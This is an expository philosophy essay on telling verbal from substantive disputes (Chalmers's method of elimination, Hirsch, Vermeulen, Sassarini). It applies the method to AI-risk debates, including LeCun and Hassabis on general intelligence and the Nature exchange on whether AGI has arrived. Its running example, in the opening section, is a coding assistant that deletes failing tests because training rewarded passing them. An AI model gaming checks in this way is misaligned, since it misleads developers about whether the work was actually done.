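# Verbal and Substantive Disputes about AI Risk: Elimination, Metalinguistic Negotiation and Conceptual Engineering

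## What makes a dispute verbal

A dispute is verbal when it arises because the parties differ over what a word means, though they agree about the things they use it to describe. Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Colin, are testing an AI coding assistant. When asked to repair a program that fails its tests, the assistant deletes the tests in one run out of twenty. Ruth and Colin have read the same logs, and they agree on how often this happens, why it happens (training rewarded the assistant for getting tests to pass, no matter how it did so), and how to fix the assistant. They also agree that the assistant has no longer-term plan behind the deletions. Ruth calls the assistant misaligned because she applies the word to any system that does what its makers did not want. Colin disagrees because he reserves the word for a system with a lasting goal of its own that conflicts with its makers' goals.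 More logs would not settle their dispute, because neither of them is mistaken about the assistant.

The wider debate about AI risk is about whether advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, up to the extinction or subjugation of humanity, and what anyone should do about it now. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a critic of the pessimists, finds the same argument in two prominent texts of 2025, the scenario "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that AI will improve at a runaway pace (an intelligence explosion), become far more capable than people (a superintelligence), and act on goals that are fatal to us (lethal misalignment). According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), pessimists add that societies must prevent this in advance, since nobody could outmanoeuvre a superintelligence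 afterwards. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) names Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among the sceptics. One of the sceptics' complaints is that talk of extinction distracts from problems AI already causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares the premises behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, suggests that the two sides disagree more often about predictions and causal mechanisms than about facts. Some of their disputes may still be verbal, because two forecasters can use the same word for different events.

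### The man, the tree and the squirrel

The stock example of a verbal dispute comes from William James's lecture *What Pragmatism Means*, published in 1907. His camping party was arguing about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man runs round the tree to catch sight of it, but the squirrel moves as fast as he does and keeps the trunk between them. The man clearly goes round the tree, but the party disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel. James told them that the answer depends on what they meant by "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south, west and north again. He does not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, because its belly faces him the whole time.

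Most of the party accepted this. One or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and protested that they had meant plain English "round", a complaint that had more merit than James allowed. He drew a general test from the episode. If a dispute is serious, someone should be able to name a practical difference that follows from one side being right. He borrowed an illustration from the chemist Ostwald, who imagined people in primitive times arguing over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise.

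A dispute can fail James's test without being verbal. *Verbal Disputes* (David Chalmers, 2011) gives the example of whether the number of odd digits among the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even. This question has an answer, but the answer makes no practical difference and can't be found by clarifying the words. A definition of a verbal dispute therefore has to mention language.

### Why two propositions are not enough

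The obvious way to bring language in is to suppose that the parties use one sentence to express two different claims, or propositions. One party asserts *p*, the other denies *q*, and both accept that *p* is true and *q* is false. This fits Ruth and Colin well, since both accept that the assistant does things its makers did not want (*p*) and reject the claim that it has a lasting goal that conflicts with its makers' goals (*q*).

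Chalmers argues that the definition is too narrow by changing the squirrel case. In his version, both parties use "go round" deferentially, intending it to mean whatever the wider community means by it, much as most people use the names of diseases or engine parts. The community has a single settled meaning, say the one about compass points. "The man goes round the squirrel" therefore expresses the same proposition whichever party uses it. One party asserts it and the other denies it. The one who denies it is wrong, and there is no second proposition on which that party could be right. But the dispute is as idle as before, because the parties agree on every movement of the man and the squirrel, and a good dictionary would settle it.

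The more heated disputants in James's example, who insisted that they meant "round" in plain English, were in something like this position. His verdict that both sides were right did not fit them. One side may well have been mistaken about what the English word means, rather than about the squirrel.

Someone could insist that the deferential dispute is a factual one about what it is for one thing to go round another. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a revised version of the paper, Chalmers lets such an opponent call the dispute "schmerbal" rather than verbal. It is pointless in the same way under either name, and the same information about usage resolves it.

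Speakers can also go wrong about their own words in ways that don't involve deference. In another of Chalmers's cases, two people agree that Sue said something false without believing it was false, and they agree about the moral status of her statement. One says that Sue lied, because he takes any false statement to be a lie, and the other denies it. The first will withdraw his claim when he thinks harder about lying. The two may have had the same concept all along, so here too there need not be two propositions, and the argument was about whether to use the word "lie".

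Chalmers defines verbal disputes by what the parties believe about meaning. A dispute over a sentence S is verbal if the parties disagree about the meaning of some term T in S, and their dispute over S arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement.

People can disagree about what a term applies to without disagreeing about what it means. Those who argue over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer share an understanding of what a murderer is. "In virtue of" requires that the difference over the word explain the difference over S, and a mere causal link is not enough. An argument about terminology might sour two colleagues so badly that they begin to contradict each other about everything, but that would not make their later quarrels verbal. As a rough check, one can ask whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree on S once they agreed on what T means. Ruth and Colin would, but the two sides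 in the Simpson case would still disagree. Chalmers offers this test only as an approximation, since settling the meaning of a word might also put people in a cooperative mood in which they give way on matters of substance.

The weak point of Chalmers's definition is its assumption that speakers have beliefs about meaning, perhaps tacit ones. Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, doubts that competence with a word requires such beliefs, and that anyone can specify which beliefs are the right ones. If a belief about whether "whale" applies to a particular animal counts, then two people who disagree about whether a distant shape is a whale are having a verbal dispute, which is absurd. If only a belief about the nature of whales counts, many competent speakers have none. Chalmers says he does not know whether objections of this kind succeed, and he treats his definition more as a pointer to a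 familiar phenomenon than as a stipulation. The objection matters little for people like Ruth and Colin, who can each say what they mean, but it has more force where nobody can define the disputed word.

### Hirsch's imagined communities

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, avoids the problem of deference in another way. On his test, a dispute is verbal when each party would be speaking the truth in the language of a community that talked as that party does. His example is an acquaintance who held that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. To work out what "cup" would mean in a community as close as possible to ours except that everyone talked as she does, Hirsch relies on the principle of charity. On this principle, other things being equal, we should prefer the interpretation that makes what a community widely accepts true or at least reasonable.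 The charitable interpretation is that "cup" in their language covers any vessel designed for drinking. "A glass is a cup" is then true in their language, while "a glass is not a cup" is true in ours, so the dispute is verbal. The test doesn't depend on whom the real woman defers to, so the deferential squirrel case also counts as verbal.

The test is hard to pass. Hirsch has a friend who believes that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. A whole community that accepted this would be ignorant of basic physics, rather than speaking truly in another language. Its members would take the claim back after a few experiments, and an interpreter has to be charitable to those retractions as well as to the original statements. Hirsch thinks that most disputes in ordinary life, science and mathematics are like the one about the ball, and a good deal of the argument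 about AI risk seems to be like this too. For example, a community that unanimously denied that future AI systems will resist being switched off would be making a forecast, and would have to withdraw it if the systems did resist. By contrast, when people disagree about whether "the assistant is misaligned", an interpreter can easily find a true reading for each side.

Chalmers thinks the test is a useful guide but misses some cases. The man who says that Sue lied need not be deferring to anybody, so he would mean the same thing in a community of people who talk like him, and would still be speaking falsely. Vermeulen's simpler complaint is that a dispute can be verbal even when the disputed statement is false on any sensible reading. Muriel, a German speaker, tells her American friend Hanna that John has bought a "beamer". She means a video projector, which is what the word means in German,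 but Hanna thinks she means a BMW and denies it. If John has bought neither, Muriel's statement is false either way. The dispute is still verbal as long as Hanna would not have objected to the claim about the projector, because it depends on whether the two of them disagree, and people can agree on something false. Similarly, two analysts who share a wrong forecast about AI can still contradict each other over what to call the event they expect.

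### Wholly, partly and merely verbal disputes

Chalmers's definition covers wholly verbal disputes. In a partly verbal dispute, a difference over a word explains some of the conflict, and a first-order disagreement (one about the world or about value) explains the rest. Suppose Ruth, who still uses "misaligned" in her broad sense, also suspects that the assistant has a lasting goal, which Colin doubts. They now disagree about the assistant as well as meaning different things by the word. If Ruth persuaded Colin about the goal, he would start to call the assistant misaligned, but they would still mean different things by the word.

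The reverse case is verbal agreement, in which people assent to the same sentence because they understand it differently. A third engineer, Omar, tells Ruth she is right that the assistant is misaligned. But he means "misaligned" in Colin's sense, and believes the assistant has been hiding a goal all along. Nobody at the meeting notices the disagreement, even though Ruth wants to correct the training reward and Omar wants to take the system offline.

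Chalmers mostly calls a dispute merely verbal when it is verbal and nothing that concerns the parties depends on how they use the word. Other philosophers use the label without the second requirement. Jenkins's 2014 definition, on which Miller builds, covers any sincere dispute in which the parties do not disagree about the subject matter and only seem to because they use some piece of language differently. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, reports wide agreement on these two conditions. In her example, a German speaker confuses "billion" with "million" and says in English that one billion is 10^6. Someone who knows the same arithmetic flatly denies this.

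All these labels apply to disputes between particular people, not to sentences by themselves. Chalmers illustrates this with the squirrel example. If we agree on how everything moved, an argument over "the man goes round the squirrel" may be verbal. If we agree that the man went round some animal but you think it was a mouse, our dispute over the same sentence is substantive. Similarly, suppose a fourth engineer, Petra, joins Colin in denying that the assistant is misaligned. She uses "misaligned" exactly as Ruth does, but she thinks that the logs are faulty and that the assistant never deleted anything. Ruth's dispute with Petra is therefore not verbal, although her dispute with Colin over the same sentence is.

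Verbalness, which is a property of disputes, is easy to confuse with nonsubstantivity, which is a property of questions and sentences. Knoll takes the second idea from Ted Sider, who counts a question as nonsubstantive if it contains an expression with several equally good candidate meanings, some of which make the answer yes and others no. "Is the pope a bachelor?" is nonsubstantive in this sense, because the answer is yes if a bachelor is an unmarried man and no if he must also be eligible for marriage. But if two people both take "bachelor" to require eligibility and disagree about whether a pope may marry, their dispute is about church law and is not verbal. Knoll concludes that neither property strictly implies the other. So a blanket verdict such as "the argument about AGI is just semantics" (AGI being artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental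 tasks) is incomplete until someone says whose argument it is.

### When the word matters

A wholly verbal dispute can still be worth having. Chalmers gives the example of law, where what counts as "murder" or "marriage" may in some sense be a question about words, but the answer can change people's lives. The same is true of contracts and promises. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two men may disagree only about the word "argument", but whether the customer got what he paid for depends on what the word means.

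"Torture" and "terrorism" also matter because calling an act by either word condemns it. A philosopher can easily separate the senses of "torture", but a community's attitude to an act may change greatly if it counts the act as torture, so what it ought to count is a serious practical question. People who disagree about this may be arguing for a view about how the word should be used, a practice that philosophers of language call metalinguistic negotiation.

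High stakes do not turn a verbal dispute into a substantive one. Chalmers imagines a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. The campers would then have money at stake, but a ruling on usage would still settle their dispute. He contrasts this with a dispute that no ruling on usage would settle, over the exact position of a particle that happens to affect the path of an asteroid towards Earth.

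Vermeulen would add another class of disputes worth having, which she calls vital verbal disputes. In these, confusion over a word affects how people define the subject of a larger debate, so those who dismiss the confusion may investigate the wrong thing. She thinks many philosophical disputes are of this kind. Chalmers is more inclined to drop the word and ask what role people wanted it to play.

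Ruth and Colin could take neither course if their company had promised a customer not to ship a misaligned assistant. They would still agree about everything the assistant does, and their dispute would be just as verbal. But they would have to settle it by working out what the promise meant, and the logs would not help them do that.

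## The method of elimination

Ruth and Colin's dispute is easy to diagnose because each can say what they mean by "misaligned". People who argue about free will or intelligence often can't define their terms, and may not know whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't require definitions, which he calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state a disagreement.

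### Barring the word

When two people dispute a sentence S and suspect that one of its terms, T, is the source of the dispute, they begin by barring T and any undisputed synonyms. Ruth and Colin would make no progress if they gave up "misaligned" and went on arguing about "unaligned". They then look for a sentence S′ that does not contain T, that they disagree about non-verbally, and whose resolution would at least partly resolve the dispute over S. If they find one, their dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least they have a closely related substantive dispute, and they can argue about S′ instead. If they can't find one, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless T is so basic that their language has no simpler words to state their disagreement. If S′ contains another suspect word, they bar that one too and repeat the procedure.

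Chalmers's easiest example is the dispute over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer. If the parties stop using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether Simpson slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. The answer would go a long way towards settling the original dispute, which is therefore not wholly verbal. The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, by contrast, is usually wholly verbal. Two astronomers who stop saying "planet" may find they have nothing left to dispute, because they agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else in its neighbourhood.

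The method can give different results for different pairs of people who dispute the same sentence. Compatibilists hold that we could have free will even if earlier events and the laws of nature determined everything we do, and incompatibilists deny it. When one pair stops using the term "free will", they may find that they still disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible in such a world. Their dispute looks substantive, though they might repeat the test on "morally responsible". Another pair may agree that determinism leaves room for some moral responsibility, but not for the higher degree that would justify punishing people because they deserve it. They disagree only about whether "free will" requires the higher degree. Chalmers suggests that P.F. Strawson and his son Galen may be a pair of the first kind, and J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom a pair of the second.

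### Disagreements that only settle usage

The astronomers in the Pluto example might also disagree about whether scientists should respect tradition, which complicates the case. If they agreed that scientists should, they would keep counting Pluto as a planet, as people did for most of the twentieth century. "Scientists should respect tradition" does not contain the word "planet", and the disagreement over it is real, so it seems to qualify as an S′.

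Chalmers rules out the disagreement about tradition because resolving it would settle the dispute over Pluto only by settling how to use "planet", and the astronomers would learn nothing about Pluto. He calls such a link metalinguistically mediated, and stipulates that an S′ with only this kind of link to S does not count. Without that rule, almost every verbal dispute would be classed as substantive, because people usually have some reason for using a word as they do. For example, Colin might say that engineers should keep "misaligned" for serious cases so that customers pay attention when they hear it, and Ruth might think that this would encourage complacency. They would then really disagree about how to talk to customers, but still agree about the assistant.

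Chalmers also gives a rough test for whether a dispute over S′ is part of a dispute over S. The test requires that the parties, if reasonable, would (i) agree that S is true if they agreed that S′ is true, and (ii) agree that S is false if they agreed that S′ is false.

Vermeulen objects that condition (i) is too strong, and she seems to be right. Suppose two testers dispute whether the coding assistant is safe to release, because one thinks that it deletes tests and leaks passwords and the other thinks that it does neither. They could come to agree that it doesn't delete tests and still reasonably disagree about whether it is safe, because of the passwords. Yet the deletions were part of their dispute. Vermeulen would drop condition (i), but if the testers had disputed whether the assistant is *unsafe*, condition (ii) would have caused the problem instead. A better repair is to require that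 at least one of the conditions holds.

This repair also seems to deal with her second difficulty, which concerns people who are wrong about what a word means. In her example, a German speaker thinks that "beamer" is English for a video projector. Suppose that Muriel and Hanna really disagree about whether John bought a projector. If Hanna came to agree with Muriel, she still shouldn't say "John has bought a beamer", because in English that would mean he had bought a BMW, so condition (i) fails. But condition (ii) holds, because if they agreed that he hadn't bought a projector, both would deny that he had bought a beamer.

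Vermeulen's third complaint is that the parties might pick a sentence about the word itself, such as "A 'beamer' is a kind of car", and mistake a disagreement about meaning for a substantive one. Chalmers already answers this by asking the parties to state their disagreement without using or *mentioning* the barred word.

Chalmers offers the method as a heuristic rather than a mechanical procedure. People use clear cases of verbal and substantive disputes to help them judge unclear ones. He concedes that the method will sometimes turn up a related substantive disagreement even when the original dispute was wholly verbal. He doesn't think this matters much in practice, because the parties will at least be arguing about something real.

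### The subscript gambit

Many disputes take the form "What is X?", with each party offering a definition. Chalmers calls his version of the method for these disputes the subscript gambit. The parties bar X and introduce two new terms, X1 and X2, one for each definition. They then ask what they still disagree about when they use only the new terms.

Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Call the first freedom1 and the second freedom2. They may disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom2, or whether freedom1 is what people really value. Either way, they now have a clearer question to argue about. Or they may agree that freedom1 is somewhat valuable and brings a watered-down kind of responsibility, and that freedom2 would be more valuable still. If they agree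 on all such questions, their dispute about the nature of freedom was merely verbal.

The parties already agree about what each kind of freedom is like and what it is worth, so Chalmers thinks they have nothing important left to find out about freedom itself. Some people will protest that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom, but he can't see what would depend on the answer. Linguists can study which definition fits ordinary usage, and psychologists can study which one fits the way people think.

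### Yudkowsky's version

Writers on AI risk knew a similar method before Chalmers published his paper. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, named it after the party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. His main example is an argument between Albert and Barry about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they can't use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations, and Barry says that it produces no auditory experiences. The argument ends because each accepts the other's claim.

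Elimination is also useful when people seem to agree. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks a group of futurists whether we will have artificial intelligence in thirty years. He guessed that at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on their consensus. If they then had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might discover that they expected quite different things.

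His rules are stricter than Chalmers's in one respect. He warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one, and tells people to describe what they would observe and how it works instead. Read strictly, this rule forbids the subscript gambit, since "freedom1" is a new word. Subscripted words are safer than most new words because they come with definitions, but the warning is still useful in debates about AI because people can easily forget a stipulated definition and go back to using the word as before.

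The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess had earlier proposed a milder remedy, which he called precization. He would have let Albert and Barry keep the word "sound" and asked them to replace their vague claim with more precise ones, which might be incompatible with one another. Like the subscript gambit, this produces several precise versions of one word. But precization only works if people can say more exactly what they mean, and elimination doesn't require this. Someone who can't define "intelligence" may still be able to say what they expect a machine to do next year.

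### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He said we are bad at chess, for instance, because we don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

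To check whether he was right, we can take the disputed sentence to be "Human intelligence is general" and bar the word "general". Neither man formally defined the word, but their arguments suggest two definitions. Hassabis appealed to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He wrote that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine. We can call an intelligence *general1* if it can in principle learn any computable task. LeCun argued from what brains can do with the resources they have. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, developed this argument two months later. It argued that people have finite time, memory and attention and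 so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". We can call an intelligence *general2* if it is efficient across most possible tasks.

Neither LeCun nor Hassabis thinks that human intelligence is general2. This is LeCun's main point. Hassabis is committed to it because he accepts the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. He grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

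They also agree about more of the evidence than the tone of the exchange suggests. Hassabis concedes that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, may not play optimally, because his time and memory are limited. But he is impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues also call human adaptability incredible, though they say it covers only the kinds of task we evolved for. They conclude that Carlsen is not objectively good at chess, but they are comparing him with the best computers, while Hassabis is comparing people with what one might expect of a hunter-gatherer.

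The two sides still disagree about general1. Hassabis says that human intelligence is general1. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. They deny having confused two kinds of intelligence, and say that people are capable of neither. They add that the question is beside the point, because a brain with finite resources could learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks either way.

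If LeCun came to accept that human intelligence is general1, he would still refuse to call it general, so Chalmers's condition (i) fails. But if Hassabis gave up that claim, he would lose his main reason for calling human intelligence general, so condition (ii) holds. On the repaired test, the residual disagreement is part of the original dispute, which makes that dispute partly verbal and "largely one of vocabulary" a fair description of it.

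### Does the residue bear on AI risk?

The residual disagreement has almost no bearing on the dangers of AI. A system that is general1 could learn any computable task if it had unlimited time and memory, but no real system has those. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and that doesn't make laptops dangerous. The fact that no finite system can be general2 doesn't show that AI is safe, because human intelligence isn't general2 either, and people still came to dominate every other species. An AI could be dangerous without being good at most possible tasks. Being better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough.

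LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, but he thinks machines can match us. Columbia Engineering reports a talk in which he said that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" but that human-level intelligence in machines is possible and desirable. He and his co-authors propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Pessimists worry about something similar to this. LeCun objects to their argument because he thinks being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. That is a substantive dispute about how AI systems will behave, and both sides can state it without the word "general".

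LeCun and Hassabis also have views about how researchers might reach human-level AI, and these matter more for risk. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun called the idea that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will get there "complete BS". Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's, and perhaps only after one or two more breakthroughs. With "general" still barred, we can replace the term with his own definition, a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. Both men therefore expect today's designs to fall short, but LeCun thinks the approach is a dead end, while Hassabis seems to think it needs a few additions.

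The answer would affect how long people have to prepare and what sort of system to prepare for. But it wouldn't show whether human intelligence is general, so it is not part of the two men's December dispute.

### What to do about the word

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their argument is merely semantic. They reply that semantics is "extremely important" when people define the goal of a field. They worry that researchers who think human intelligence is general will try to imitate it, which they consider much too narrow a goal.

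Vermeulen's main objection to elimination is that it can't resolve vital verbal disputes, such as one over whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. One philosopher defines terrorism as violence against non-combatants for political purposes. Another defines it as violence against some people, intended to spread fear among many others, for political purposes. If they stop using the word, or attach subscripts to it, their own dispute will end. But everyone else will go on arguing about terrorism without knowing exactly what the subject is. Nobody will have decided whether either definition picks out a morally distinctive kind of violence, or whether the debate needs a third definition.

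As a remedy, Vermeulen adapts Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, in which people revise a word to suit their aims. She also thinks the choice of labels matters. A debate about "violence against non-combatants for political purposes" would be cumbersome, and some philosophers want to keep the word "race" because racism would be harder to bring up without it. She accepts subscripts as a stopgap but doubts a field could use them for long.

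Chalmers has a good reply to most of this, which is to ask what role people want the word to play. The two philosophers can ask whether there is a morally distinctive kind of political violence, and what makes it distinctive, without using the word "terrorism". Similarly, AI researchers can ask whether they should build systems with the breadth of an educated adult or systems that learn important new tasks quickly, without using the word "general". These questions cover most of what Vermeulen wants people to discuss. Only the choice of label remains, and Chalmers agrees that it can matter in practice.

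Her objection is a useful warning to people who stop as soon as they have a verdict. LeCun disagrees with other researchers about what the field should aim for, but this disagreement does not count towards the verdict on "Human intelligence is general", because resolving it would settle that sentence only by settling how to use "general". Someone who concluded that the dispute was mostly about vocabulary and then lost interest would miss a disagreement about where a great deal of money and effort should go.

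### What a fish is

Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, doubts that many of the standard examples are verbal disputes. A fisherman and a biologist agree that whales are warm-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have lungs, but the fisherman says that whales are fish and the biologist denies it. Most philosophers would say they mean different things by "fish". Sassarini suggests that they may instead disagree about what it is to be a fish. The fisherman thinks a fish is any vertebrate that lives in water, and the biologist thinks it also has to be cold-blooded and have gills.

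A dispute about what fish are is different from a dispute about what the word "fish" means, because two people could disagree about what fish are without ever having come across the English word. A dictionary might tell them what the word means, but to find out what fish are they would have to ask which way of grouping animals gives the simplest and most explanatory classification.

Sassarini gives the example of polar bears and brown bears, which may have separated about 500,000 years ago but can still interbreed and produce fertile offspring. Whether they belong to one species seems to depend on whether ancestry or interbreeding matters more, and nobody could settle that by studying how people use the word "species". A dispute also isn't verbal just because the parties disagree about a word as well. Newtonian and relativistic physicists, for example, might disagree about what "mass" means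 only because they disagree about mass itself.

An obvious objection is that if the biologist is right about what fish are, then "whales are not fish" just means that whales are not cold-blooded water animals with gills. The fisherman already accepts this, so the two seem to agree about everything. Sassarini replies that this is an instance of a puzzle Gottlob Frege described in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, the first as it appears in the evening and the second as it appears in the morning. Jane, who has never heard the name "Phosphorus", believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening. The puzzle is whether she also believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening.

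On some theories of belief she does, because it is the same planet whatever she calls it, while on others it depends on how she thinks of the planet. Sassarini argues that whether the fisherman and the biologist completely agree also depends on which theory of belief is right. Even if they do, Sassarini sees nothing wrong with their dispute, because on the same theory many respectable disputes would involve complete agreement too.

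Chalmers replies that someone who knows that the man goes round the squirrel in the compass sense, and not in the other sense, already has the important facts. At worst, they don't know one of those facts under a particular description, which would interest only someone studying language.

Frege's example supports Chalmers here. People who don't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus don't know that the bright object in the evening sky is the same as the one in the morning sky. They could bar both names and still disagree about that. With "fish" barred, the fisherman and the biologist have nothing comparable to dispute, unless they disagree about which grouping of animals explains more. They can state that disagreement without the word "fish", so elimination would reveal it. Sassarini would say that the answer tells them what fish are, and Chalmers that it helps them decide how to use "fish", but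 on either view they would need the same evidence to find it.

On Sassarini's approach, LeCun and Hassabis could be disagreeing about what it is for an intelligence to be general. This fits the charge that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence, which sounds like a claim about two kinds of thing. But suppose they came to agree on whether human intelligence is general1, what AI systems will be able to do, and what researchers should try to build. It is hard to think of anything either of them could then investigate to find out which definition was right.

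## Artificial general intelligence: whether it has arrived and when it will

LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about whether human intelligence is general. Others argue about whether machines already have AGI and, if not, when they will. In a February 2026 Nature essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AGI is here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, judging the same large language models, replied in Nature that it isn't, and published a longer version of their reply as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

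### The case that AGI is here

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They assume that people have general intelligence and ask what having it requires. It can't require perfection, since even experts make mistakes. Nor can it require mastery of every task, since no individual has that. They also deny that it requires a humanlike mind or a body that moves. People would call an alien intelligent if it could answer any question by radio, and Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not diminish when he began to depend on synthesised speech.

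Their other main premise is about evidence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They think we should judge machines in the same way. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth (abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area). They sort the evidence into three tiers:

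- basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough for a Turing test;
- gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do the models. While they were discussing the question, another group at their university found that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real humans for human.

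The essay's opening definition seems more demanding than the argument that follows it. Most adults can learn a new job over several months, or organise building work that takes weeks. These look like cognitive tasks that a human can do, but success at conversation and exam problems is weak evidence of the ability to do them. Daniel Story noticed a similar mismatch in a comment on the Daily Nous article. The essay defines AGI by comparison with human abilities, but later says that requiring the abilities that involve movement is an anthropocentric bias. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the essay, argues that the essay shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

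### The case that it is not

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks". They read the early literature as requiring a system to cope with new situations, apply what it learned in one area to another, and avoid systematic failures.

They distrust benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train a model on material that closely resembles the questions. The model may then do badly in a real setting that differs only slightly from the test. They also distrust the Turing test, because much simpler chatbots, such as Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed it by fooling inexpert judges with conversational tricks.

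They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then sort photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the evaluators often withheld judgement, while the models tended to classify the source confidently.

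These are good reasons to test models on many kinds of task, but weaker reasons to look beyond behaviour altogether, because the models' behaviour in the uncertain cases revealed the difference.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply their own standard and find that current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, react too much to the wording of a prompt, and depend on people to set up and check their work. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues would not count this estimate against AGI, because they regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of it.

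### What is left of the exchange

If both sides stop using "AGI" and "general intelligence", part of their dispute disappears. Chen and colleagues agree that current models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as answering accurately but only when asked. Both groups therefore agree that the models lack lasting goals, though only Quattrociocchi and colleagues count this as a failure.

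Tim Maudlin, another commenter on Daily Nous, imagined an enormous look-up table containing a suitable reply to anything a person could type. It would pass every typed test, but he thinks it obviously wouldn't be intelligent. He and Chen would probably have nothing left to dispute about the table if they couldn't use the word "intelligent", because they would agree about how it works and what it would type.

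Maudlin's other argument holds up better. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they know that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, he thinks that what we know about how engineers built a system should affect what we infer from its answers. We can restate this without the disputed word by saying that good answers on some tasks may be weaker evidence of good answers on others when they come from a machine rather than a person.

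This is also the main remaining disagreement between the two sides in Nature. Chen and colleagues reject the charge that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the models remain brittle outside prepared tests. Experiments could show who is right, and the result should affect both sides' verdicts, so the dispute is only partly verbal.

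Quattrociocchi and colleagues would add that their opponents have changed the meaning of "artificial general intelligence". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines. Today's chatbots are broader than a chess computer, and Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* relied on that contrast when it declared that machines had achieved "the key property of generality". It is less clear that chatbots are humanlike. But this history shows only how people have used the term, and Chalmers's rule against metalinguistically mediated disagreements excludes that.

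### The arrival of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

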